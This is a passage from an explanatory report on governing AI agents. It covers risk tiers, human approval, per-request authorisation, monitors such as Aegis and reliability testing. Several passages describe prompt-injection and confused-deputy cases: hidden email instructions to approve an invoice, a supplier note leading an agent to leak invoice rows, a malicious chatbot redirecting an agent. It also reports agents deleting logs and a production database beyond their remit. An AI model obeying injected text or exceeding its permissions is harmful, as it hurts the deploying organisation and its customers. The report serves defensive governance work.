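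How much a manager must do is less clear. Addleshaw Goddard infers from older cases about failed IT projects that managers should consider what the tool is for, understand what it depends on, look closely at how their firm tested and approved it, and keep checking its performance. These steps don't settle every situation. In Addleshaw Goddard's example, a manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after being advised that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. Average handling time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same outcome as before, only faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

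Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules. Much would presumably depend on what happened after launch. At 10,000 cases a year, a 5% failure rate harms 500 customers. A manager whose monitoring caught the problem after the first 20 customers were harmed would have a much better defence than one who learned of it from customer complaints.

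Confidence that the senior managers regime can cope with AI has weakened. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23*, a 2023 summary of responses to a discussion paper it issued with the FCA, respondents said that existing governance structures, including the regime, were sufficient for AI risks. By January 2026 the Treasury Committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque AI tools, and it asked for guidance on the level of assurance expected of senior managers.

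The FCA's examples of good and poor practice followed on 19 October 2026. Governance and accountability is one of the guidance's three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA had found weak oversight, unclear accountability and governance that lagged behind deployment.

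Personal liability gives executives a strong reason to ask questions before launch, but it can also put them off useful tools. Addleshaw Goddard notes evidence given to the committee that fear of liability may be holding back adoption in some areas.

### Singapore's risk factors

Once an agent has an owner, the owner has to decide how much freedom to give it. IMDA defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is), and lists factors that raise each. The right-hand column applies them to the shop's refund agent.

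| Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use | Little tolerance for error; important processes depend on the agent | Handles money, but in small sums |
| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with memory that lasts between sessions | Sees names, addresses and orders; keeps notes on complaints |
| Access to outside systems | The agent could leak data to them or overload them | Connects to a payment service and email |
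| Scope of action | Power to change data as well as read it; a wide range of tools | Can pay and send emails, but little else |
| Reversibility | Actions that create obligations or that nobody can recall | The shop can ask for money back but cannot unsend an email |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Follows a set procedure, with some judgement about faults |
| Task complexity | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each | Few steps, but the refund policy has exceptions |
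| Exposure to outside systems | The agent reads material that outsiders control | Reads messages from anyone |
| Outside provider or operator | The deployer has limited sight of the agent and limited control | Depends on whether the shop bought it |
| System complexity | Several agents, feedback loops, hand-offs | One agent |

Outside systems appear under both headings because the agent can harm them and malicious text can reach the agent through them. A shop that let the agent send data only to the payment service would reduce the first risk but not the second.

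IMDA gives no weights or cut-off scores, so each deployer must decide how to combine the factors. One common method is to multiply the probability of a failure by its cost. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays one request in 200, at an average of £40. The expected loss is 20p a request. Suppose also that the agent's broad permissions create a one-in-a-million chance, at each request, of destroying records that would cost £5 million to rebuild. That adds £5 a request, 25 times the expected loss from wrong refunds. On these invented figures, the shop would gain far more by narrowing those permissions than by making the agent better at judging refunds.

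Nobody knows such probabilities before launch, least of all for attacks. IMDA therefore recommends threat modelling, in which staff write out the steps an attacker might take, and taint tracing, in which they follow untrusted data through the system. For the refund agent, the trace starts with the customer's message. The message enters the model's context and can influence the plan, which determines the amount in the payment call. The message may also end up in the notes on earlier complaints, so a malicious line could affect a later case. A score of "medium" for exposure to outsiders would not have revealed that second route.

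Some risk always remains after these measures. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable, which is another reason to have a named person accept it.

### Four degrees of human involvement

The assessment should determine how closely people supervise the agent. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
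- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. The person can pause it or take over the work at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step, such as wiping a database or paying out more than a preset limit. It then needs approval.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

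The £100 limit puts the refund agent in the third group. If every refund needed approval, the agent would be in the second. "Observes" in the last group is a little misleading, because there may be nobody watching when the agent acts. An audit a week later can show what went wrong, but it can't undo an irreversible action.

These degrees fit individual actions better than whole agents. The shop can let its agent look up orders freely and still require a person to approve a large payment. The next section explains how software enforces that requirement.

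Agents can be used on sensitive subjects if their role is narrow enough. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, uses them to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow calls them. They extract figures, write drafts and check them. Human reviewers validate the memo, and the agents have no authority over whether the bank accepts the client.

Internal scrutiny can also increase with an agent's autonomy. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Those at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's technology architects, with testing where appropriate. Reviewers therefore spend less effort on a meeting summariser than on an agent that can change clinical documents. MSD is also building software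 to enforce its policies while agents run, and intends to have it in place before enabling the higher levels of autonomy.

### How Dayos sorted its tickets

Dayos, the Singapore company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent, scored each type of ticket before launch on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The score placed each type in a tier, which determined how much freedom the agent had and how it worked.

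| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | What the agent does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low; fully reversible | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user agrees | The user who raised the ticket; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate; partly reversible | Reads logs, queries connected systems, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | An engineer, before anything changes |
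| 3 | 10% | High; hard to reverse | Nothing | Staff do the work |

The account is the company's own, and Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on. IMDA published the three questions but no scores or cut-offs, so an outsider can't repeat the exercise.

Two details of Dayos's tiers look weaker. In tier 1, the person who asked for the agent's action also confirms it. That works for a forgotten password, because the user knows whether the new one works, but it is a poor check on a request for access to files, because the user wants the access. Dayos also puts access requests in tier 1 and changes to permissions in tier 3, although granting access usually means changing someone's permissions. There may be a sensible line between the two, such as whether the person's job already entitles them to the access, but the published case doesn't give one.

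The agent also reads each incoming ticket, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. People scored the types of ticket in advance, but the agent decides which type each ticket is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, the careful rules for tier 3 never apply. Dayos partly addresses this problem. For each tier 1 action, the system records how the agent classified the ticket and how confident it was, and the reviewer sees a sample of those records. This audit should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones.

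Despite these gaps, the scheme is better than a single setting for the whole agent. It kept the agent away from live systems and security changes, and it made the reasons explicit enough to criticise. Dayos says it will reconsider automating some tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

A risk assessment before launch rests largely on guesses about how the agent will behave. In a phased deployment, the deployer gives the agent little autonomy and access at first, gathers evidence, and extends both if the agent does well. IMDA suggests limiting the early phases by user, tool or system, for example by starting with trained staff and lower-risk internal systems.

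GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did all three when it introduced two AI coding assistants in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, and only on systems that held less sensitive data and were not critical infrastructure. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through MCP. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to reach approved MCP servers, and had testers attack the new safeguards. It then began a second phase, which extends the assistants to developers in other government agencies and later to outside contractors. GovTech is also expanding tool access in steps, starting with the design program Figma.

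Constant approval requests tired users in the first phase, so GovTech let them run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could carry out some commands without asking. This is a reasonable trade, because limiting the actions available to the agent compensates for its greater autonomy. However, GovTech's account includes no failure rates and no threshold that the assistants had to meet before the second phase.

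Such a threshold would need more evidence than people tend to expect. If an agent has a constant error rate $p$ and handles $n$ independent cases, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate of about $3/n$. After 300 refunds without a mistake, the shop could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it was below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 refunds without a mistake. Both figures assume that future requests will resemble past ones, but an attacker will try to send requests that differ from them.

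Autonomy should also shrink after failures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to roll it back. They also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and safeguards to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. It makes sense to restrict an agent automatically but not let it expand its own scope, because a wrongly restricted refund agent delays customers by a day, while a wrongly trusted one keeps paying out.

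IMDA proposes a formal change review for increases in an agent's autonomy. An adjustment to autonomy or a new model may need a full governance review, while a minor change, such as refining a prompt, can have a lighter one. This distinction can be hard to apply because, by IMDA's definition, autonomy depends partly on the agent's instructions. Replacing "follow the refund procedure" with "use your judgement to keep the customer happy" is a small edit that greatly increases autonomy. Reviewers would do better to assess what the agent can now decide than how much of the text has changed.

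### Can commercial pressure bend the tiers?

All of these schemes depend on the judgement of people who often gain from a particular answer. Each type of ticket that moves from tier 2 to tier 1, for example, saves an engineer's time. A manager under pressure to cut costs can, without lying, call a moderate harm low, or call an action reversible because staff can usually undo it.

Dayos's third question is especially easy for a company to interpret in its own favor. If a person can't realistically review each step, that could be a reason to keep the agent away from the task or to let it work alone. A company with too few engineers could score human review as unrealistic and give the agent more autonomy, even though the score reflects only its own staffing. The FCA's finding that governance lags behind deployment is consistent with this concern, but it doesn't show that commercial pressure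 caused the lag.

Defenders of risk tiers can reply that written criteria at least let reviewers check these judgements. For example, Dayos described password resets as fully reversible, and a reviewer can test that claim by looking for a reset that went to the wrong person and checking whether the intruder read anything before staff corrected it. If Dayos had only told its agent to handle the easy tickets, a reviewer would have no claim to test. Ropes & Gray advises financial firms to keep a file of approvals, committee minutes, risk assessments, test results and records of repairs ready for supervisors.

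The reply is sound, but it depends on someone reviewing the risk assessment. A bank's supervisor can demand to see the assessment, and a senior manager may have to defend it. The shop has no such supervisor for its refund agent, and IMDA's framework is voluntary, so the shop's assessment could go unread for years. Staff can also fill in the assessment after management has decided to launch.

A deployer can reduce these problems by dating every score, recording who changed it and why, and giving the scoring to someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the result. PwC's separate risk team is a partial safeguard, but by PwC's account it only advises. The deployer can also check the history of the scores. If types of ticket keep moving towards more autonomy and none moves back after an error, cost is probably determining the scores.

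## How are risky actions stopped before they happen?

A rule that refunds above £100 need a person's approval has no effect unless software holds the payment until someone approves it. That software has to sit between the agent and the payment system, where the agent can't bypass it. It also has to establish which agent is making the request, what action it is requesting and on whose behalf.

### Checking a single action

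The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking identity and authorisation at every request, using a central policy decision point. This is a service that compares a request with the organisation's rules and returns a decision. Suppose the refund agent wants to pay a customer £45 for the kettle. A system built on the agencies' advice would work roughly like this:

1. The agent signs its request with a cryptographic key that no other agent holds, and the system confirms that the key belongs to an approved agent.
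2. The policy decision point compares the request with the current rules and facts, including the amount, the order and the customer.
3. It allows the payment, blocks it or sends it to a person.
4. If the payment can go ahead, the system issues a credential that covers only this payment and expires within a minute or so.
5. The payment service verifies the credential and pays.

The agencies ask for these "just-in-time" credentials only for high-impact or privileged actions. Looking up a delivery date hardly needs one.

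Many deployers instead give the agent a long-lived API key, a kind of password for software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its identity specialists, warns that such a key doesn't prove who is using it. The key also tends to give access to everything a service offers, and people often leave it unprotected in configuration files and logs. The token at PocketOS was just as broad and unprotected. A credential limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production database.

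An attacker can still misuse a short-lived credential by changing the payment after the check. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a design that ties each credential to one exact payment, an expiry time and a single-use number. In the prototype, the control software rejected all eight attempts to change the recipient or payment route and all four attempts to reuse a credential.

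### Why a check at start-up fails

A permission reflects the facts at the time of the check. Suppose the system confirms at 8 a.m. that the refund agent may issue refunds, and never checks again. At 10 a.m. an employee refunds the kettle by hand. At 11 a.m. the security team discovers that an attacker controls a scheduling component from another supplier, and withdraws the component's access. An agent that still relies on the 8 a.m. check can refund the kettle again and keep serving the attacker's requests. The security agencies call this a stale "allow" decision. In their support-ticket scenario, a stale decision lets the attacker reach customers' accounts.

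Checking each request prevents both errors, as long as the policy decision point has current order records and permissions. But the agent then depends on that service, which can fail. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system is down or when no approval policy covers the action. An outage would then delay refunds, which is better than issuing them unchecked.

### The confused deputy

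A check can also run every time and still test for the wrong thing. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests through it. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have accessed directly. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

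This is the confused deputy problem, and it doesn't require hacking. In another scenario, an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can write to the whole file system, so it deletes the logs.

In both cases the agent had permission, but the person behind the request did not. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Put as a formula, the permissions that count are those that the agent and the person share:

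$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{person}}$$

The update agent is allowed to delete logs but the employee is not, so the deletion fails. Likewise, customers are entitled to refunds only on their own orders, so a message asking the refund agent to refund someone else's order should fail, however persuasive it is.

The formula works only if the system knows who the person is. NIST reports that people commonly hand their own passwords to agents, so a service cannot tell the two apart. The formula also fails when the person has wide powers and the malicious text comes from elsewhere. Suppose a finance director asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one email contains a hidden instruction to approve an invoice. The director is allowed to approve invoices, and perhaps the agent is too. Least privilege should stop the payment, since summarising an inbox requires no access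 to payments.

Some violations are visible only across several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so checking that request alone does not reveal the violation.

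One proposed control is a monitor that tracks where each file came from. It treats each new file as possibly containing anything the agent read to write it, which is cautious but avoids losing track of sensitive data. In a test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### NIST's concept paper on agent identity

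Most of the parts for such a system exist, but nobody has settled how to combine them for agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a project on this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, proposes demonstrating existing identity standards on agents. The paper imposes no requirements. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

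Among the candidate standards, OAuth lets a person give an application limited access without handing over a password, and MCP already uses it. OpenID Connect adds proof of identity. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software, SCIM creates and removes accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control expresses detailed rules about who may do what to which resource.

Besides listing standards, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines several pieces of data into an answer more sensitive than any of them, and whether the user may see it. Their other questions include how an agent can prove its authority, how to link its actions to a person's authorisation, and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection succeeds.

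The project would begin with agents that organisations use internally for office work, security and software development. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, so it would do little for a bank whose customers send their own agents.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has since published a summary of them and now takes feedback continuously. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

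### Structural limits, rules and instructions

A deployer can restrict an agent in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they rely on a model behaving well.

| Type of limit | In the refund case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural limit | The agent has no tool for changing bank details | Another tool may reach the same system |
| Rule-based check | Software holds any payment above £100 | Covers only what somebody wrote down, so three payments of £90 may pass |
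| Model-based check | A second model looks for abusive language in emails | Makes mistakes, and attackers can try to mislead it too |
| Instruction in the prompt | "Never refund more than £100" | Works only while the model follows it |

IMDA applied this reasoning to OpenClaw in a May 2026 case study, which drew on the experience of GovTech, Singapore's cyber security agency and companies including Grab and Microsoft. The case study recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because guardrails in the prompt "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". An injected instruction can bypass a guardrail, and what happened to Summer Yue's inbox is an example of one being forgotten. IMDA's main framework adds that safeguards in prompts tend to vary between users, whereas a system-level rule can apply to everyone.

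OpenClaw's default settings are permissive, so choosing the right type of control is not enough. IMDA advises deployers to tighten the settings, give the agent its own credentials, and use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. They should then attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions block them.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, takes structural limits further with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected area of hardware. The agent receives only reference numbers, so an injected instruction can't make it reveal a salary. However, the published account includes no attack tests, and the hardware can't correct a transfer limit that a person set too high.

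Gong and colleagues compared three designs on 36 synthetic attacks. All 36 attacks succeeded with no independent check, 20 succeeded with checks inside the software that coordinates the agent, and none succeeded with a separate control system. The test used no live language model, and the researchers note that perfect scores are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing. The result therefore supports the logic of separating the check from the agent, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks get through.

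Rules also require the software to recognise what a tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, using only the tools' descriptions. In a simulation where users had banned a whole category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in it.

### The Aegis test

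Aegis is a firewall that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It extracts the text from each call, scans it for risks and applies the deployer's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before any of them had an effect. The attacks included prompt injection, unauthorised tool use and data theft. Aegis also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

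The result is good evidence that checking every call is fast enough to be practical, which is all that Nian and colleagues claim. It is much weaker evidence about safety. By the same $3/n$ rule as for the shop's refunds, 48 successes are compatible with Aegis missing up to 6% of attacks. That bound assumes the 48 were a random sample of the attacks a deployer will face, but somebody chose them, and a real attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes. A scan of individual calls might also miss the auditor's file, since nothing in the final call looks wrong.

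Aegis's 1.2% false alarm rate is a bigger problem than it looks. If an agent makes 2,000 calls a day and two of them are attacks, Aegis would stop about 24 harmless calls as well as the attacks. Staff reviewing the stopped calls would find about 12 false alarms for every real attack, and they might soon start approving calls without checking them.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a different system, Agent-Sentry, which learns normal patterns of action from past runs and combines them with fixed rules and a model that reviews ambiguous cases. It reportedly stopped 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. These figures are weaker than the previous system's. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but a deployer would do better to plan for some misses.

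### Which actions need a person's approval?

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing anything that may create liability. It also lists irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, payments and messages, and unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits. The security agencies mention system resets and outbound network connections, and they would hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

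Read literally, IMDA's list covers every refund and every email to a customer, which is most of what the refund agent does. The shop has to narrow the list, for instance with the £100 limit or risk tiers like Dayos's.

The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary, because a message that can get the agent to pay double can also get it to classify the payment as routine. Even without an attacker, an agent that has misread the refund policy will probably also misjudge the risk of its mistake. The agent can safely be allowed to request extra approvals, but not to skip those the rules require.

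Reviewing every action soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes about 17 hours a day. Reviewing only the riskiest 5%, or 100 actions, takes 50 minutes. Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess, since median decision times in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues ranged from 16 seconds with a bare prompt to 39 seconds with a full log.

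Reviewing only the riskiest 5% of actions saves work, but how many harmful actions it stops depends on the ranking. If ten of the 2,000 actions are harmful and the ranking puts eight of them in that 5%, the other two go ahead without review, and the reviewer still has to recognize the eight as harmful.

### How well do people review agents' actions?

The evidence so far suggests that people do not judge approval requests very well, although the screen they use affects how well they do. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens, to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

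| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

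More information clearly helped. The benefit of the summary over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. At these rates, a reviewer with a bare prompt would stop three or four of the eight harmful actions in the riskiest 5%, and a reviewer with the summary would stop about six. Real reviewers may do worse, since harmful requests are much rarer at work than in this experiment.

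Yan tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those seven. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that call, the rate is about 32%, and the actions participants allowed still include reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

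Letting people write their own rules in advance led to worse results. Participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, when they approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they saw. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the raw approval rates.

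People probably become less careful when they have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a reason, and reports that the automatic reviewer matched or beat people on every measure tested. A blog post by Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that the human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer caught 89%. It also reports that people blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, so an independent repeat of this test would be valuable.

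Constant prompts also lead people to turn the control off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, one prompt showed the command to run a script but not what the script would do.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) provides some evidence in favour of supervision. People who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Some also missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Stopping an agent does little harm in an experiment, but a shop that stopped every unexpected refund would soon frustrate customers by keeping them waiting.

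Deployers can improve how they ask people for approval. IMDA advises short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before the agent starts, instead of only accepting or rejecting single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

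Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval for a type of command can be permanent within a project. A permanent approval may later allow a command the user wouldn't want, so CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language.

### Watching the approvers

Automation bias is hard to see because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. IMDA suggests tracking how long people take to respond as well as the override rate, which is how often they reject or change an agent's action, since very short response times may also be a sign of careless review. Deployers can also look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

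Override rates are hard to interpret alone. If one refund request in 200 is wrong, a perfect approver rejects 0.5% of all requests, and one who approves everything without looking rejects none. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of requests. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

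Response times are a little more useful, but only for people using the same screen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fastest group made the most unsafe approvals, yet the group with the consequence summary was faster and more accurate than the group with the log. Slow reviewers can fail too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who ran tests and inspected an agent's output but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they found the defects.

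A more direct measure would be to plant requests known to be wrong and count how many the approver catches. The shop could submit a £140 refund for an order that doesn't exist, with the payment disabled in case somebody approves it. Twenty such requests over a month would show more about an approver's attention than thousands of ordinary approvals.

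## How is an agent tested before and after it goes live?

Testing a chatbot mostly means reading its answers. For the refund agent, testers also need to check the payment and the steps that led to it, because the agent could send a customer a perfect reply and still pay the wrong amount.

### What testers measure

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the whole task, follows policy, calls the right tools correctly and handles errors or unusual cases. An agent can fail at any of these and still give a reply that looks good.

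| What testers check | A pass in the refund case | A failure the reply could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | The right customer receives the right amount | The agent says it has paid, but no money has left the account |
| Policy compliance | A £140 refund waits for approval | The agent makes two payments of £70 |
| Tool calling | The agent looks up the order, then pays against that order number | The agent pays against an older order of the same value |
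| Robustness | The payment service times out, and the agent checks whether the payment went through | The agent tries again and pays twice |

An ordinary program can check much of this by comparing the payment record with the order. Unstructured reasoning is harder to check, so IMDA suggests using people or a second language model. Someone also has to review the whole run, because each £70 payment looks fine by itself.

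Checking only the final result can also miss errors. If the agent skips the date check on a kettle that happens to be within the refund period, the customer gets the correct refund, but the agent may get the next customer's refund wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task.

Testers also need to check whether the agent respects each user's access rights. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers staff questions from company data. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested it with seven user accounts across four areas of the business. The testers used restricted accounts to steer conversations gradually towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They compared the replies with those that authorised accounts received, so that they could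 tell leaked figures from invented ones. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

### Simulated environments and Singapore's trial with Google

To test an agent, developers usually build a simulated environment with realistic data and tools that have no effect outside it. AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank.

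IMDA wants the test environment to match the live one as closely as possible, but warns against giving an agent access to real systems too early. The test environment also needs to be isolated from production systems. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent found a token that worked in production.

Google and three Singapore agencies (IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. They tried the agents on three public-sector tasks: checking government digital services for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

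In the chatbot tests, the agent had to send prompts to other chatbots, based on real attempts to make chatbots break their rules. It handled different languages and formats well, but it had trouble reproducing long replies accurately because it worked from screenshots. The testers also built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions for the agent. In some runs, the agent obeyed and went to the web address the chatbot gave it. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites would limit this.

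The social assistance test checked whether the agent would leave irrelevant personal details out of an application. In a significant number of cases, it included them. The testers had logged the agent's reasoning at each step and could see that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. A developer could address both mistakes with clearer instructions, though a form that accepts only the necessary fields would be a firmer limit.

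IMDA's account gives no failure rates, so the trial is weak evidence of how often such agents go wrong. It is more useful for showing how to test them, because a test that checked only whether the application went through would have missed the privacy failure.

### How much does a clean test show?

An agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. Suppose each step goes right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing a 50-step task is

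$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

About 39 tasks in 100 would fail. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time, which means roughly one error in 5,000 steps.

Treating an agent's errors as independent is a simplification, because agents sometimes notice an error and fix it, and errors often cluster in the same difficult cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on clustering. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants, and ran each question six times. It then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

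| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall. Even so, the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra grows from under seven points on a single try to 29 points when the model has to be right every time.

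If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on the same few questions. A deployer would generally prefer that pattern, since testers can find a consistent error and keep the agent away from the cases that cause it.

Clustering also affects how many independent trials a test contains. As with the shop's 300 refunds, if 300 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or about 100 failures in 10,000 actions. A single failure among the 300 raises that upper limit to about 1.6%.

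The 300 trials need to be different cases. If the shop instead runs 30 refund requests ten times each, and the agent's errors depend on the particular request, the repeats will mostly give the same result. The shop may then have little more than 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be nearer 10%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their error rates are probably higher than those for everyday questions. They also tested single questions without tools, so the results don't measure agents directly. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. However, 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters for agents that work from screenshots.

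In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents using 15 models on two benchmarks. They proposed twelve measures covering consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and the severity of failures. To score consistency of outcome, they ran each task several times, found the share $p$ of runs that succeeded, and averaged $(2p-1)^2$ across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

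Suppose two refund agents each get 90% of cases right across ten types of refund. One is always right on nine types and always wrong on the tenth, so it scores 1. The other is right 90% of the time on every type, so it scores 0.64. The shop can have staff handle the type that the first agent gets wrong, but the second agent could fail on any request.

In a February 2026 paper, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Some newer models have improved quickly. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 tries right 49.7% of the time, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so 73.7% of the time. A deployer should still ask for a consistency figure, because a model with a high average score can be inconsistent.

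### Red teaming

Ordinary test cases show how an agent handles ordinary customers. In red teaming, testers simulate attacks to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. They often test agents by attempting prompt injections through emails, files or web pages.

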